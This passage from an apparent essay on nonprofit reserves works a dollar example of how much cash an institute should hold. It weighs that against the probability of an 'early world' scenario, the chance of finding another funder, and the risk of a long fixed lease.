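| 50% | 7.7 | 4.3 |

The first dollars of a reserve can be worth that much. Suppose the institute's income has halved and a new grant will arrive three months after its money runs out. Another $625,000 would keep ten staff in their jobs until then. It would buy three months of their work, and save $1 million in severance and the $1.25 million that replacements would be paid in the six months before they became useful. Together these are worth $2.9 million, 4.6 times the $625,000. A board that gives the early world a 20% probability should therefore keep enough to cover such a gap. At 50%, that reserve is barely worth keeping, and only if a crash is fairly likely.

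Dollars above the floor are worth less, because they only delay cuts the institute will have to make anyway. If no new grant is coming, even the first $625,000 just pays for three more months of work. So the value of a reserve depends heavily on the chance of finding another funder, which is lower when every funder owns the same shares.

A board that gives the early world at least a 50% probability can reasonably decide to spend down its reserve, but it should avoid commitments that last longer than its money. If the example institute signs the fixed lease and spends its reserve by the end of 2028, it will still owe up to $1.8 million in rent with nothing set aside to pay it.
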